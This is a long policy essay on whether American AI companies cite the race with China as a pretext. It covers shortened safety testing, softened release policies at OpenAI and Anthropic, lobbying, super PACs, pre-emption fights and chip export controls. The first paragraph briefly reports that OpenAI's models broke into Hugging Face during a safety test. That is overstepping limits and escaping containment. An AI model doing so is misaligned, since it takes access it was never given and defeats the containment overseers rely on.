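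By July 2026, some outside testers again had only days for testing, where they had once had weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Axios describes this in the context of American companies' race to get models to market, but also reports that good tests have become very expensive because they use so much computing power. A week before the article, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a safety test. So longer testing also carries risk, at least when the test environment is poorly contained.

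Competition with China is a stronger argument against very long tests than against moderate ones. If the American lead over China is about seven months and Chinese laboratories do no testing, six months of testing before every release would use up most of the lead, while four weeks would use up about an eighth. A company with an American competitor only weeks behind, however, could lose its place during even four weeks of testing. A company that cuts testing from four weeks to four days is behaving as if its lead were only weeks long, but the American lead over China is months long.

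### Exceptions for careless rivals

The leading companies publish policies on what they will do before releasing a dangerous model. Two of these policies have provisions for when a competitor is less careful. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it updated the day before it released o3, sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model with High ability in biology, for example, could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model without safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk.

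Under the heading "Marginal risk", OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that the danger would already exist, so OpenAI's precautions could do less to reduce it. OpenAI would first have to confirm the release and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the exception included Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks.

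These are serious conditions, although OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them. The trigger is "another frontier AI model developer", with no mention of China or any other country, so a careless release by xAI would count just as much as one by DeepSeek. When OpenAI later published a separate document for regulators, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, so the exception is still available (OpenAI).

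Anthropic's revision of February 2026 went further. Its earlier policy had committed it to keeping the risks from its own models acceptably low whatever other companies did, and to pausing if it could not. Anthropic dropped that promise for fear that if it stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to the July version of the revised text, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

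Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that case. It will then wait until it is at least as careful as they are.

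That leaves out the situation the race argument is about, in which a careless competitor is close behind. The second promise requires evidence about *every* competitor, so one careless laboratory anywhere is enough to release Anthropic from it. Anthropic can still choose to wait, and in late 2026 it put off training its next model by at least six weeks, but neither promise would require it to wait in that situation.

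Semafor reported that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes an initial reaction that was "rather negative". It also points out that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection. The policy did weaken promises about future models.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, writes about "developers" and "competitors". It mentions countries only as regulators who should harmonise their rules or as states whose spies might steal a model. This is odd if the race between states is what stops Anthropic from pausing. Amodei has argued at length that a Chinese lead would be a disaster, and an American competitor's lead would not be one in the same sense. A policy built on that fear could have kept the promise to pause whenever the only companies close behind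 were American. But "competitors" includes Chinese laboratories, and a company may prefer not to name a country in a document that it expects regulators in several countries to read. The wording shows that fear of any careless rival is enough to loosen these promises, but not which rival the drafters had in mind.

### What the founders wrote to each other

Private records could settle that, and a lawsuit has made years of emails between OpenAI's founders public. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued it for abandoning its charitable mission. The case went to trial in April 2026, and in May the jury found that he had sued too late (Fortune (2026)), so nobody ruled on the founders' motives.

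The early emails between OpenAI's founders are mostly about Google, which had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity would probably not stop developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". That November Musk proposed the name Freemind for the new laboratory, as the opposite of "Deepmind's one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes this and other trial exhibits. Musk also wanted to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending" (Fortune (2024)). In February 2016 he told Greg Brockman, another founder, that they would get the best people in the world "or we will get whipped by Deepmind".

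Musk gave the same account in court ten years later. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent. He traced OpenAI's founding to an argument with Google co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above AI's.

Musk raised China in July 2017, when he sent Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, a news article about Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", he wrote. "Maybe another reason to change course." Brockman agreed completely and outlined a path from charity to for-profit company in 2018 and then to a government project, for which he wrote question marks instead of a date.

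This is real evidence of private concern about China, from the week Beijing published its plan. But Musk was worried about theft more than about being overtaken, and he called it *another* reason. He, Brockman and Sutskever had wanted to change OpenAI's non-profit structure before they mentioned China. In December 2016, Musk had written that DeepMind was moving very fast and that making OpenAI a non-profit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move". Eight days before the email about China, Brockman reported that Musk had said the non-profit structure might no longer be right, and noted that he and Sutskever agreed.

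In January 2018 Musk was still measuring OpenAI against Google, writing that it was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Musk's car company Tesla, agreed and suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would serve as its "cash cow". Musk left the board the next month. In December 2018 he told OpenAI to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it", and OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in March 2019, according to a timeline it published to defend itself.

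Altman gave a different account in Washington. *The New Yorker* reported in 2026 that he claimed there was a Chinese "Manhattan Project" while requesting billions of dollars of government money for OpenAI. When intelligence officials asked for his source, he answered, "I've heard things" (Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*). Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* reports, from the same investigation, that OpenAI's leaders considered playing world powers off against one another. They dropped the idea months later, after some employees had threatened to quit.

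In private, the founders mostly worried about Google, while in the same period Altman warned officials about China. That is close to what one would expect if China were a pretext. It does not prove that it was, because at least one of Altman's colleagues had raised China in private, and Altman may have believed a rumour he could not source.

The emails are also limited as evidence about today's releases. They date from before ChatGPT, when OpenAI had almost nothing to sell, and they are about money, staff and control. No Chinese laboratory was near the frontier then, so the founders had little reason to fear one as much as DeepMind. Both sides in the lawsuit also chose which messages to publicise. Nothing comparable exists for the years since 2022 except the reported code red memo, which was also about Google.

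### Does it matter what they release?

Companies release consumer products to the public fastest. If rivalry with China were the main reason for haste, they should hurry most with products that matter for security. Yet Anthropic held back Claude Mythos, which was strong enough at hacking to worry governments, from everyone but its chosen partners. In July 2025, xAI added a flirtatious animated companion to its chatbot within a week of releasing Grok 4. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, and in September it launched personal agents called Dots, which browse, send email and shop for their users. Fortune describes Dots as competitors to Meta's Muse and an agent from an American startup. It is difficult to see how any of these launches affects the balance of power with Beijing.

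Food & Water Watch, a campaign group that wants a pause on new data centres, argues in *The Real “AI Race” Isn’t With China* (2026) that Americans are paying "so Silicon Valley can race itself". The group also states that the latest Chinese model outperforms the leading American ones. If true, that would give American companies a good reason to worry about China, but they are still well ahead on most measurements.

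Defenders of the companies can reasonably reply that the same model that runs a shopping agent can also look for holes in a power company's software, so nobody can sort releases neatly into consumer products and weapons. Consumer products also help pay for models that can be used as weapons. Training a frontier model is expensive, and American companies have far more money for it than Chinese ones because they have far more customers. An advertisement in ChatGPT helps to buy chips for the next model. Karpathy's "cash cow" email made a version of this argument in private, with Google as the rival.

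Companies need revenue, but that is a weak reason for launching a month earlier. A hypothetical company that earns $36 billion a year and has a product that would add 10 percent would lose $300 million by waiting a month, less than 1 percent of a year's revenue. Companies mainly fear that customers will go elsewhere in the meantime and stay there. If those customers go to another American company, though, their money still pays for American chips and research. The United States loses mainly if they switch to a Chinese model, as some have done where price matters most.

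## What have companies asked for and gained by citing the race?

American technology companies have cited China when opposing privacy, antitrust and safety laws, and when asking for copyright relief, quicker permits, defence contracts and a federal rule that would override state AI laws. They have been much more successful at stopping laws than at getting new ones passed. The companies would have wanted most of these things anyway, though their requests for electricity and defence work are fairly consistent with a contest with China.

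### Privacy and antitrust

In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg testified to senators about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He told them that restrictions would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. His example was facial recognition, where the argument has some force because those systems improve with more pictures of faces. It has much less force for the scandal, because stopping a consultancy from harvesting Facebook profiles would not have helped China. Two years earlier, Zuckerberg had jogged around Tiananmen Square while he was courting the Chinese government, according to Transformer.

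In May 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's second-in-command, answered calls to break up the company by telling CNBC that nobody was going to break up the Chinese companies. Her point is reasonable if companies need to be large to pay for research, but she also needed to show that Facebook had to own Instagram to compete with China.

According to the AI Now Institute, industry used the arms race as a main argument against a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust bills and a bill on AI accountability. Congress passed none of them. Opponents of these measures also had other arguments and plenty of money, so nobody can say how much the China argument contributed to their defeat. According to Responsible Statecraft, Meta put more than $85 million into the American Edge Project, a group whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation".

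Companies' requests for lighter regulation are older than the race argument. Google and Facebook were resisting privacy and antitrust rules in Europe and the United States well before Beijing published its AI plan in 2017. By April 2025, Google was preparing to argue in an American court that breaking it up would harm national security.

### A safety bill in California

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most advanced models test them for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

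OpenAI opposed the bill too. Sam Altman had told Congress in May 2023 that regulation was "essential", but the AI Now Institute notes that within only fifteen months OpenAI was lobbying against what the institute calls a minor safety provision. China can hardly explain the change, because Beijing's ambitions were as well known in 2023 as in 2024, and DeepSeek did not release R1 until five months after OpenAI opposed the bill. OpenAI said it wanted federal rules instead of state ones, which is a fair distinction. But in March 2025 it asked the White House for a federal scheme that companies could join "on a purely voluntary and optional basis".

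Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. Eight Democratic members of Congress had urged him to worry about "the innovation economy of California", and Responsible Statecraft reports that the bill's opponents widely used ordinary economic arguments, saving national security arguments for Washington, where they work better. The bill might well have failed even if nobody had mentioned China. A year later, Newsom signed a narrower safety law by the same state senator, Scott Wiener.

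### OpenAI's list

OpenAI's letter to the White House was its contribution to the AI Action Plan. Its author was Christopher Lehane, the company's head of global affairs. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China and found one in every proposal. Lehane (2025) made requests in five areas:

| Request | Why China makes it urgent, according to Lehane | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
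| Pre-emption of state AI laws | States can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones | No federal law |
| Export controls that keep chips from China and open other markets | American AI should spread before Chinese AI does | Mixed |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted work | Chinese developers will use everything regardless | OpenAI is still lobbying for it |
| Money and quick permits for data centres | Investment will otherwise go to projects backed by Beijing | Faster federal approvals, but local resistance |
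| Quicker government purchases of AI | Beijing has ambitious targets for using AI in its own administration | Largely granted |

Some of the items have little to do with competing with China. Lehane wanted to let families spend their tax-free college savings on training for heating and air-conditioning technicians. Data centres need cooling, and the idea may be a good one, but it is hard to believe that it came from fear of the Chinese Communist Party.

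Lehane was fairly careful in some of the letter's claims about China. He described DeepSeek's R1 as "at best on par with several US models" and called the American lead narrow but real. But he gave no source for calling DeepSeek "state-controlled", or for writing that there was "little doubt" that Chinese developers would have unlimited access to data. Lobbying letters often lack sources, so this is only mild evidence against his good faith.

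Lehane used his strongest language on copyright. American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", and OpenAI wants that to cover training AI models. If Chinese developers can use all the data and American ones lose fair use, Lehane wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". But American companies that lost fair use could still pay for the data. This would be expensive and would hurt small developers most, but companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing could probably afford it. OpenAI also needed fair use long before it linked the issue to China. Authors and newspapers were already suing it, and it had told a British House of Lords committee that nobody could train today's leading models without copyrighted work.

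Google asked for much the same thing that month, and Silicon Republic's *US AI Action Plan* (2025) reports that the company also named privacy law as an obstacle to getting data. The Action Plan released in July did not address copyright. OpenAI was still lobbying on copyright in the summer of 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*.

The request for faster permits fits the race argument better. China has a real advantage in electricity, and Lehane wrote that American transmission lines can take ten years or more to complete. He proposed exempting some AI projects from federal environmental review, for example with "a national security waiver". But others already wanted faster permits, including oil and gas companies. In 2024 those companies joined technology lobbyists in supporting a Senate bill to speed up approvals for energy projects.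 Like Yandle's corn growers, they gave a new reason for an old request, arguing that America's "leadership in global innovation" depended on it.

The federal government gave the companies much of what they wanted here. In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) thanked the government for the Action Plan and for a new Energy Department effort to streamline the state-by-state approvals that were holding up power projects. But in November 2026, voters in 43 cities chose to restrict data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

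### Overriding the states

Lehane complained that state legislators had introduced 781 AI bills in the first ten weeks of 2025. He wanted companies that joined the voluntary federal scheme to be protected from state laws on the safety of frontier models. His example was SB 1047, which had been vetoed nearly six months earlier.

He had a point about enforcement, because California can fine OpenAI but can do very little about a DeepSeek model that anyone can download. But this applies only to some state laws. Many others deal with fraud, deepfakes or children's safety, and overriding those would not help the US compete with China.

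The industry also makes arguments for pre-emption that have nothing to do with China. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association that pre-emption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the association's head, Matt Schruers, complained at a panel in December 2026 that some states require companies to check users' ages while limiting the data they would need to do it.

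Pre-emption has been the industry's biggest failure so far:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill |
| 11 December 2025 | President Trump ordered a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and cut states with "onerous" ones off from some federal broadband money |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
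| 14 May 2026 | Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a milder one, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued |
| 4 June 2026 | Two members of the House, one from each party, proposed overriding state AI laws for three years |
| 1 July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules can override laws like Colorado's |
| 23 July 2026 | The same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding their own rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports for the largest models |
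| 19 November 2026 | The bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published a summary, though not the full text, of a rewrite that would let stricter state laws stand |

*Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) covers the June proposal. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

Colorado is the only state where the federal campaign seems to have weakened a state law, and it did so before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC, a privacy organization, as saying the new version of the law drops "many important safety and testing requirements". Connecticut's governor, by contrast, signed a broad AI law despite the trade association's request for a veto.

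In early December 2026, no federal law yet overrode state AI laws, and one the industry would like had become less likely. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-author, who has not accepted the changes. The bipartisan National Governors Association has also asked Congress to let states keep protecting consumers, workers and children.

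### Defence contracts

The race argument fits the companies' requests best in defence, because the American military has to prepare for the Chinese army whatever the companies are doing.

When he ran Scale AI, Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. He was presumably counting only government or military money, because American companies far outspend Chinese ones. During this period Scale won a $249 million contract and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, though the government need not spend the full amount. Palantir had been selling software to American intelligence agencies for years before 2017, so the race enlarged an existing business.

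Other companies moved towards the military later. OpenAI deleted its ban on military uses of ChatGPT in January 2024. Meta offered its Llama models for national security work that November. In February 2025 Google dropped a rule, adopted in 2018 after employees protested, against using its AI for weapons. These companies had turned down business for years, and over the same period American officials became more worried about China. The reversals are consistent with a genuine change of mind, but also with a decision that the contracts had become too big to refuse.

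In the March 2025 letter, Lehane asked the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to pay for custom models trained on classified data. He also asked for faster security approval of commercial AI tools, which takes 12 to 18 months in government and one to three months in business. His proposal would let agencies use new AI services about a year sooner. This is one of the few cases where a company explicitly cited the race when asking for faster deployment, and it concerned deployment in government.

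### What the companies spend in Washington

Lobbying totals show how much companies care about federal policy, though not why. In 2025 the largest technology companies together spent more than $100 million for the first time, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and Meta spent more than any other company in any industry. These are the figures in millions of dollars:

| Company | All of 2025 | Latest quarter with a figure |
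|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | 5.9 (July–September 2026) |
| Amazon | 17.9 | 4.4 (January–March 2026) |
| Alphabet (Google) | 13.1 | 2.9 (January–March 2026) |
| Nvidia | 4.9 | 2.2 (July–September 2026) |
| OpenAI | nearly 3 | 1.5 (July–September 2026) |
| Anthropic | at most about 3.5 | 2.1 (July–September 2026) |

Meta's third-quarter figure comes from Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. OpenAI's 2025 total comes from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*, and Anthropic's is an upper bound calculated from its quarterly spending. Nvidia's 2025 total was about seven times its 2024 total. Anthropic's spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

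*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the Washington watchdog group POGO, puts what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent on lobbying in the third quarter at $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year earlier. The companies' filings add up to only about $5.8 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the difference to accounting, because Nvidia reports its costs under the tax code and the others report theirs under the lobbying law.

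Lobbyists must also list the subjects they work on. That summer OpenAI's lobbyists listed copyright, security tests, safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Anthropic's listed children's online safety, the electricity costs of data centres and chip export controls, and Nvidia's listed chips, 6G networks, quantum computing and competition policy. Of these subjects, only export controls are mainly about China. But the filings don't record what the lobbyists said, and someone arguing about copyright may well have brought up DeepSeek.

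The lobbying industry has grown along with AI. More than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, reported working on AI in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*. Many represent hospitals, banks and media companies, which have their own reasons to care about AI rules.

### Two super PACs

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz. It is a super PAC, an American campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It wants light federal rules and set out to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Its rival, Public First, wants stricter rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that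 none of the money went to elections.

Public First spent more than $63 million on the 2026 midterms and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote his state's AI safety law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He lost the Democratic primary in June.

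Leading the Future may have regretted winning, because OpenAI employees protested so strongly that Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million. Both networks became cautious as the public turned against data centres. A few days before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to closely contested general-election races.

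Forty-one of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, compared with ten of Public First's 17, but many of the 41 were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Leading the Future spent a lot on Senator Darline Graham, who lost in heavily Republican South Carolina, and on Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then supported state AI rules.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". This is wrong about the two networks, since the one that wants more regulation spent more, but it is closer to the truth once individual donors are included. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Elon Musk gave more than $445 million, but he has many political interests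 besides AI.

Super PAC spending is weak evidence on whether China is a pretext. One super PAC, Leading the Future, spent heavily against the author of a state AI safety law, and it would have done so whether its donors feared China or only wanted light regulation.

### The pitch and the "countries plan"

In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published a long investigation of Altman with two stories from 2017, when OpenAI was a small non-profit laboratory.

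Altman told American intelligence officials about a Chinese "Manhattan Project" while asking for government money, a claim that one of them called a sales pitch. According to Kanchwala, Altman repeated the claim in several meetings and promised proof, which never arrived. Officials looked into it and found no sign of such a project. Altman stressed national competition to officials, but told people worried about safety that AGI needed careful international coordination.

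If Altman was repeating a rumour, it may have grown out of the national AI plan that Beijing published that year. But he had months to check it, and he was asking for money the whole time. He gave no source and repeated the claim after failing to support it, so it does badly on the test of evidence. This is probably the strongest single piece of evidence that a company leader has used China as a pretext, though it concerns a request for money, not a product release.

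Page Hedley, OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, had proposed ways to avoid an international arms race, such as a body through which countries could cooperate on safety. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, Brockman suggested roughly the opposite, an idea some at OpenAI called the "countries plan". The company would play world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps by getting them to bid for its technology. Hedley summed up the reasoning as "It worked for nuclear weapons, why not AI?" Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the idea as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation has to give OpenAI money because not paying becomes dangerous.

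OpenAI calls this account "ridiculous" and says that nobody took such a plan seriously and that "ideas were batted around at a high level" about ways to encourage countries to cooperate. *The New Yorker*, which reviewed documents from the time, reports that the plan was popular with executives, who dropped it only after employees talked of resigning. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders* reports both versions. Clark now works for Anthropic and has a reason to make OpenAI look bad, but the documents and the accounts of several former employees together outweigh a general denial.

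If the account is right, at least one OpenAI leader saw rivalry between countries as something the company could create and make money from. This is hard to reconcile with a sincere belief that China must not get AGI, because China would have been one of the bidders. But the company never carried out the plan. Brockman had also privately agreed with Musk that year about the danger of Beijing taking whatever OpenAI developed, so he may not have had a settled view.

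### Has the race made the big companies harder to challenge?

Critics such as the AI Now Institute argue that the race argument has helped a few companies gather power. This can be power over the market, which leaves customers with few alternatives and keeps new competitors out, or power over the government, which lets a company shape or block the rules even when it faces fierce commercial competition.

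The requests differ in how much they would protect large companies from smaller ones:

- Weak antitrust enforcement protects them directly, since the point of antitrust law is to break up or restrain dominant companies.
- Defeating SB 1047 also helped the largest developers in particular, because the bill covered nobody else.
- Copyright relief probably does the reverse. If every developer had to buy licences, OpenAI and Google could pay and a start-up often could not. Authors and publishers would be the losers from free use.
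- Pre-emption is similar, since a small company has more trouble following 50 sets of rules than Google does.
- Permits and loans for data centres help whoever can afford to build them. Lehane presented OpenAI as one of the "newcomers" competing against established cloud companies, which was fair in 2025.

Two proposals in Lehane's letter would have favoured established developers more openly. One of his suggested criteria for the fast route into government was that a company have its own model in the top 20 on a recognised test. A start-up that builds a good product on another company's model would fail that criterion. He also suggested that friendly countries ban Chinese-made models that violate privacy or create security risks. The security concern may be sincere, but Chinese open-weight models are among the cheapest alternatives to OpenAI's.

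The market gives mixed evidence. The cost of entry is enormous because, as Lehane explained in his letter, a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Taking this literally and using logarithms to base 10, $100 million would buy a score of 8, $1 billion a score of 9 and $10 billion a score of 10. A newcomer with $1 billion would therefore need ten times as much to match a company that spends $10 billion, but that company's extra $9 billion has bought it only one point.

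Newcomers have succeeded, however. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, and five years later it is one of the leading developers. But Anthropic took billions of dollars from Amazon and Google, as OpenAI did from Microsoft, so the established companies own part of their challengers.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. Five companies of equal size give 5 × 20² = 2,000, and six give about 1,667. The 2023 American merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The United States has about five developers near the frontier (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI), and their shares are unequal, which raises the index. Including Chinese companies would lower it only a little if shares are measured by revenue, because they earn much less. If shares are measured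 by downloads of open models, Chinese companies lead and the market looks far less concentrated.

Falling prices suggest strong competition. Lehane wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold every year, and gave the example of a 150-fold drop in the price per token (a fragment of text about the length of a short word) between early 2023 and mid-2024. Better chips and methods explain part of this, and a monopolist would also pass on some of its savings, but a company without close competitors would have little reason to cut prices so steeply.

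There is little sign that citing China has yet given any AI developer lasting control of the market. The small number of companies at the frontier is due more to the large amounts of money and computing power required than to any favour from Washington. Nvidia probably has the most market power. Its value rose from about $1.2 trillion at the end of 2023 to nearly $6 trillion in October 2026, but American policy towards China has cost it sales.

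The evidence of influence over government is stronger. David Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI before he went to the White House. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, came from Scale AI, and Sriram Krishnan from Andreessen Horowitz. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and so did Altman personally. The AI Now Institute argues that the arms race makes these companies look "too strategically important" to fail. It also reports that OpenAI has threatened to move its business abroad if the American government does not support it enough, which seems inconsistent with the company's position that America must win.

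This influence has limits. The Trump administration continued antitrust cases against Google and Meta that it could have dropped. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Two-thirds of midterm voters told pollsters that AI would do more harm than good, which gives politicians of both parties a reason to keep their distance from the industry.

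Blocking a law takes much less influence than passing one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out after the election, so 41 senators are enough to stop federal safety rules. But 41 senators can also stop a bill that would pre-empt state laws, and as long as Congress does nothing, states can keep writing their own.

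## Do companies support race policies that cost them money?

Chip export controls are a better test of companies' sincerity than most lobbying, because they reduce some American companies' sales and help others. The main companies have all backed the export policy that suits their own business. They have made real sacrifices on other issues, and the best documented one slowed the government's use of AI.

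### How the rules changed

The October 2022 export controls restricted chips that combined high computing power with fast data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower connections and was legal to sell to China. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* describes how Washington closed that gap a year later and extended the controls to Chinese-owned companies abroad. Nvidia then sold China the H20, which is better at running models than at training them.

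The Biden administration added a worldwide licensing rule for chip exports in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. The Trump administration also blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then let them resume after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally lobbied Trump, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), a critical essay on American chip policy. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* reported plans to let Nvidia and its competitor AMD sell chips to China if they gave the government 15 percent of the revenue.

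In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 to China, this time in return for 25 percent of the proceeds. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that he called the payment a tariff. The payment does not make the chip any less useful to the Chinese army. The decision fits the view that winning the race means selling American technology, and the payment gives the government a financial stake in the sales.

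In January 2026, the Commerce Department stopped presuming refusal and began judging applications case by case. The conditions include independent testing in the United States and a cap on sales to China at half the number sold to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. By the end of May, companies had applied to sell 3.4 million chips and the department had approved 879,868, according to Mathur in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. More than 30 percent of the approved chips were for companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military.

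Few of them had arrived by July. Beijing restricted imports, and around 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong in November.

This was the position in early December 2026:

| Chip | Description | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H800 | Made for China, with slower connections | Barred since 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 and H200 | The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best | Legal with a licence, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
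| AMD MI325X | Similar to the H200 | Legal with a licence |
| Nvidia Blackwell and Vera Rubin | Nvidia's two newest generations | Barred |

Meanwhile, a scandal at Nvidia had changed the politics. In November Huang admitted an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that American authorities were investigating over the diversion of chips to China. American officials suspect that the woman worked for Chinese intelligence. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told senators that he had not believed this and had never given her confidential information. Lau and colleagues recount that he resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board.

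A new Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November covers data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance, which equals roughly 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass chips on.

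Congress may soon go further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that leaders of both houses have agreed to add three bills to the annual defence package, which has passed every year for half a century. One would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, another would require companies to track exported chips, and the third would restrict chip-making equipment.

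### Does selling chips keep China dependent?

Huang argues that Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, which will use the money to improve its chips and compete with American ones around the world. If they buy from Nvidia, they build their software and data centres around American products, and switching to another supplier becomes expensive. "Shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad", he told investors in 2025, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wanted to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack".

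Lisa Su, who runs AMD, sounds more moderate than Huang. She told the Axios summit that the most advanced chips should be under export controls, but that there was also an opportunity to get American technology "out into the world". In practice, their positions are close. Huang also accepts some limits for national security, and Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that both companies lobbied the White House to soften this year's chip bills.

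Dario Amodei of Anthropic replies that China is determined to build its own chip industry whatever Americans do, that this will take many years, and that selling it chips gives it "a big boost during that time". In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he granted that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but he expected the critical period to come between 2026 and 2030, which made the later date "almost irrelevant".

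Amodei also thinks the controls could give American companies time to work on safety. A country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back, and only the second leaves it time to be careful. With a two-year lead, he said, American companies might spend six months making sure their own systems were safe. On this argument, the race is a reason for chip controls and against hurried deployment.

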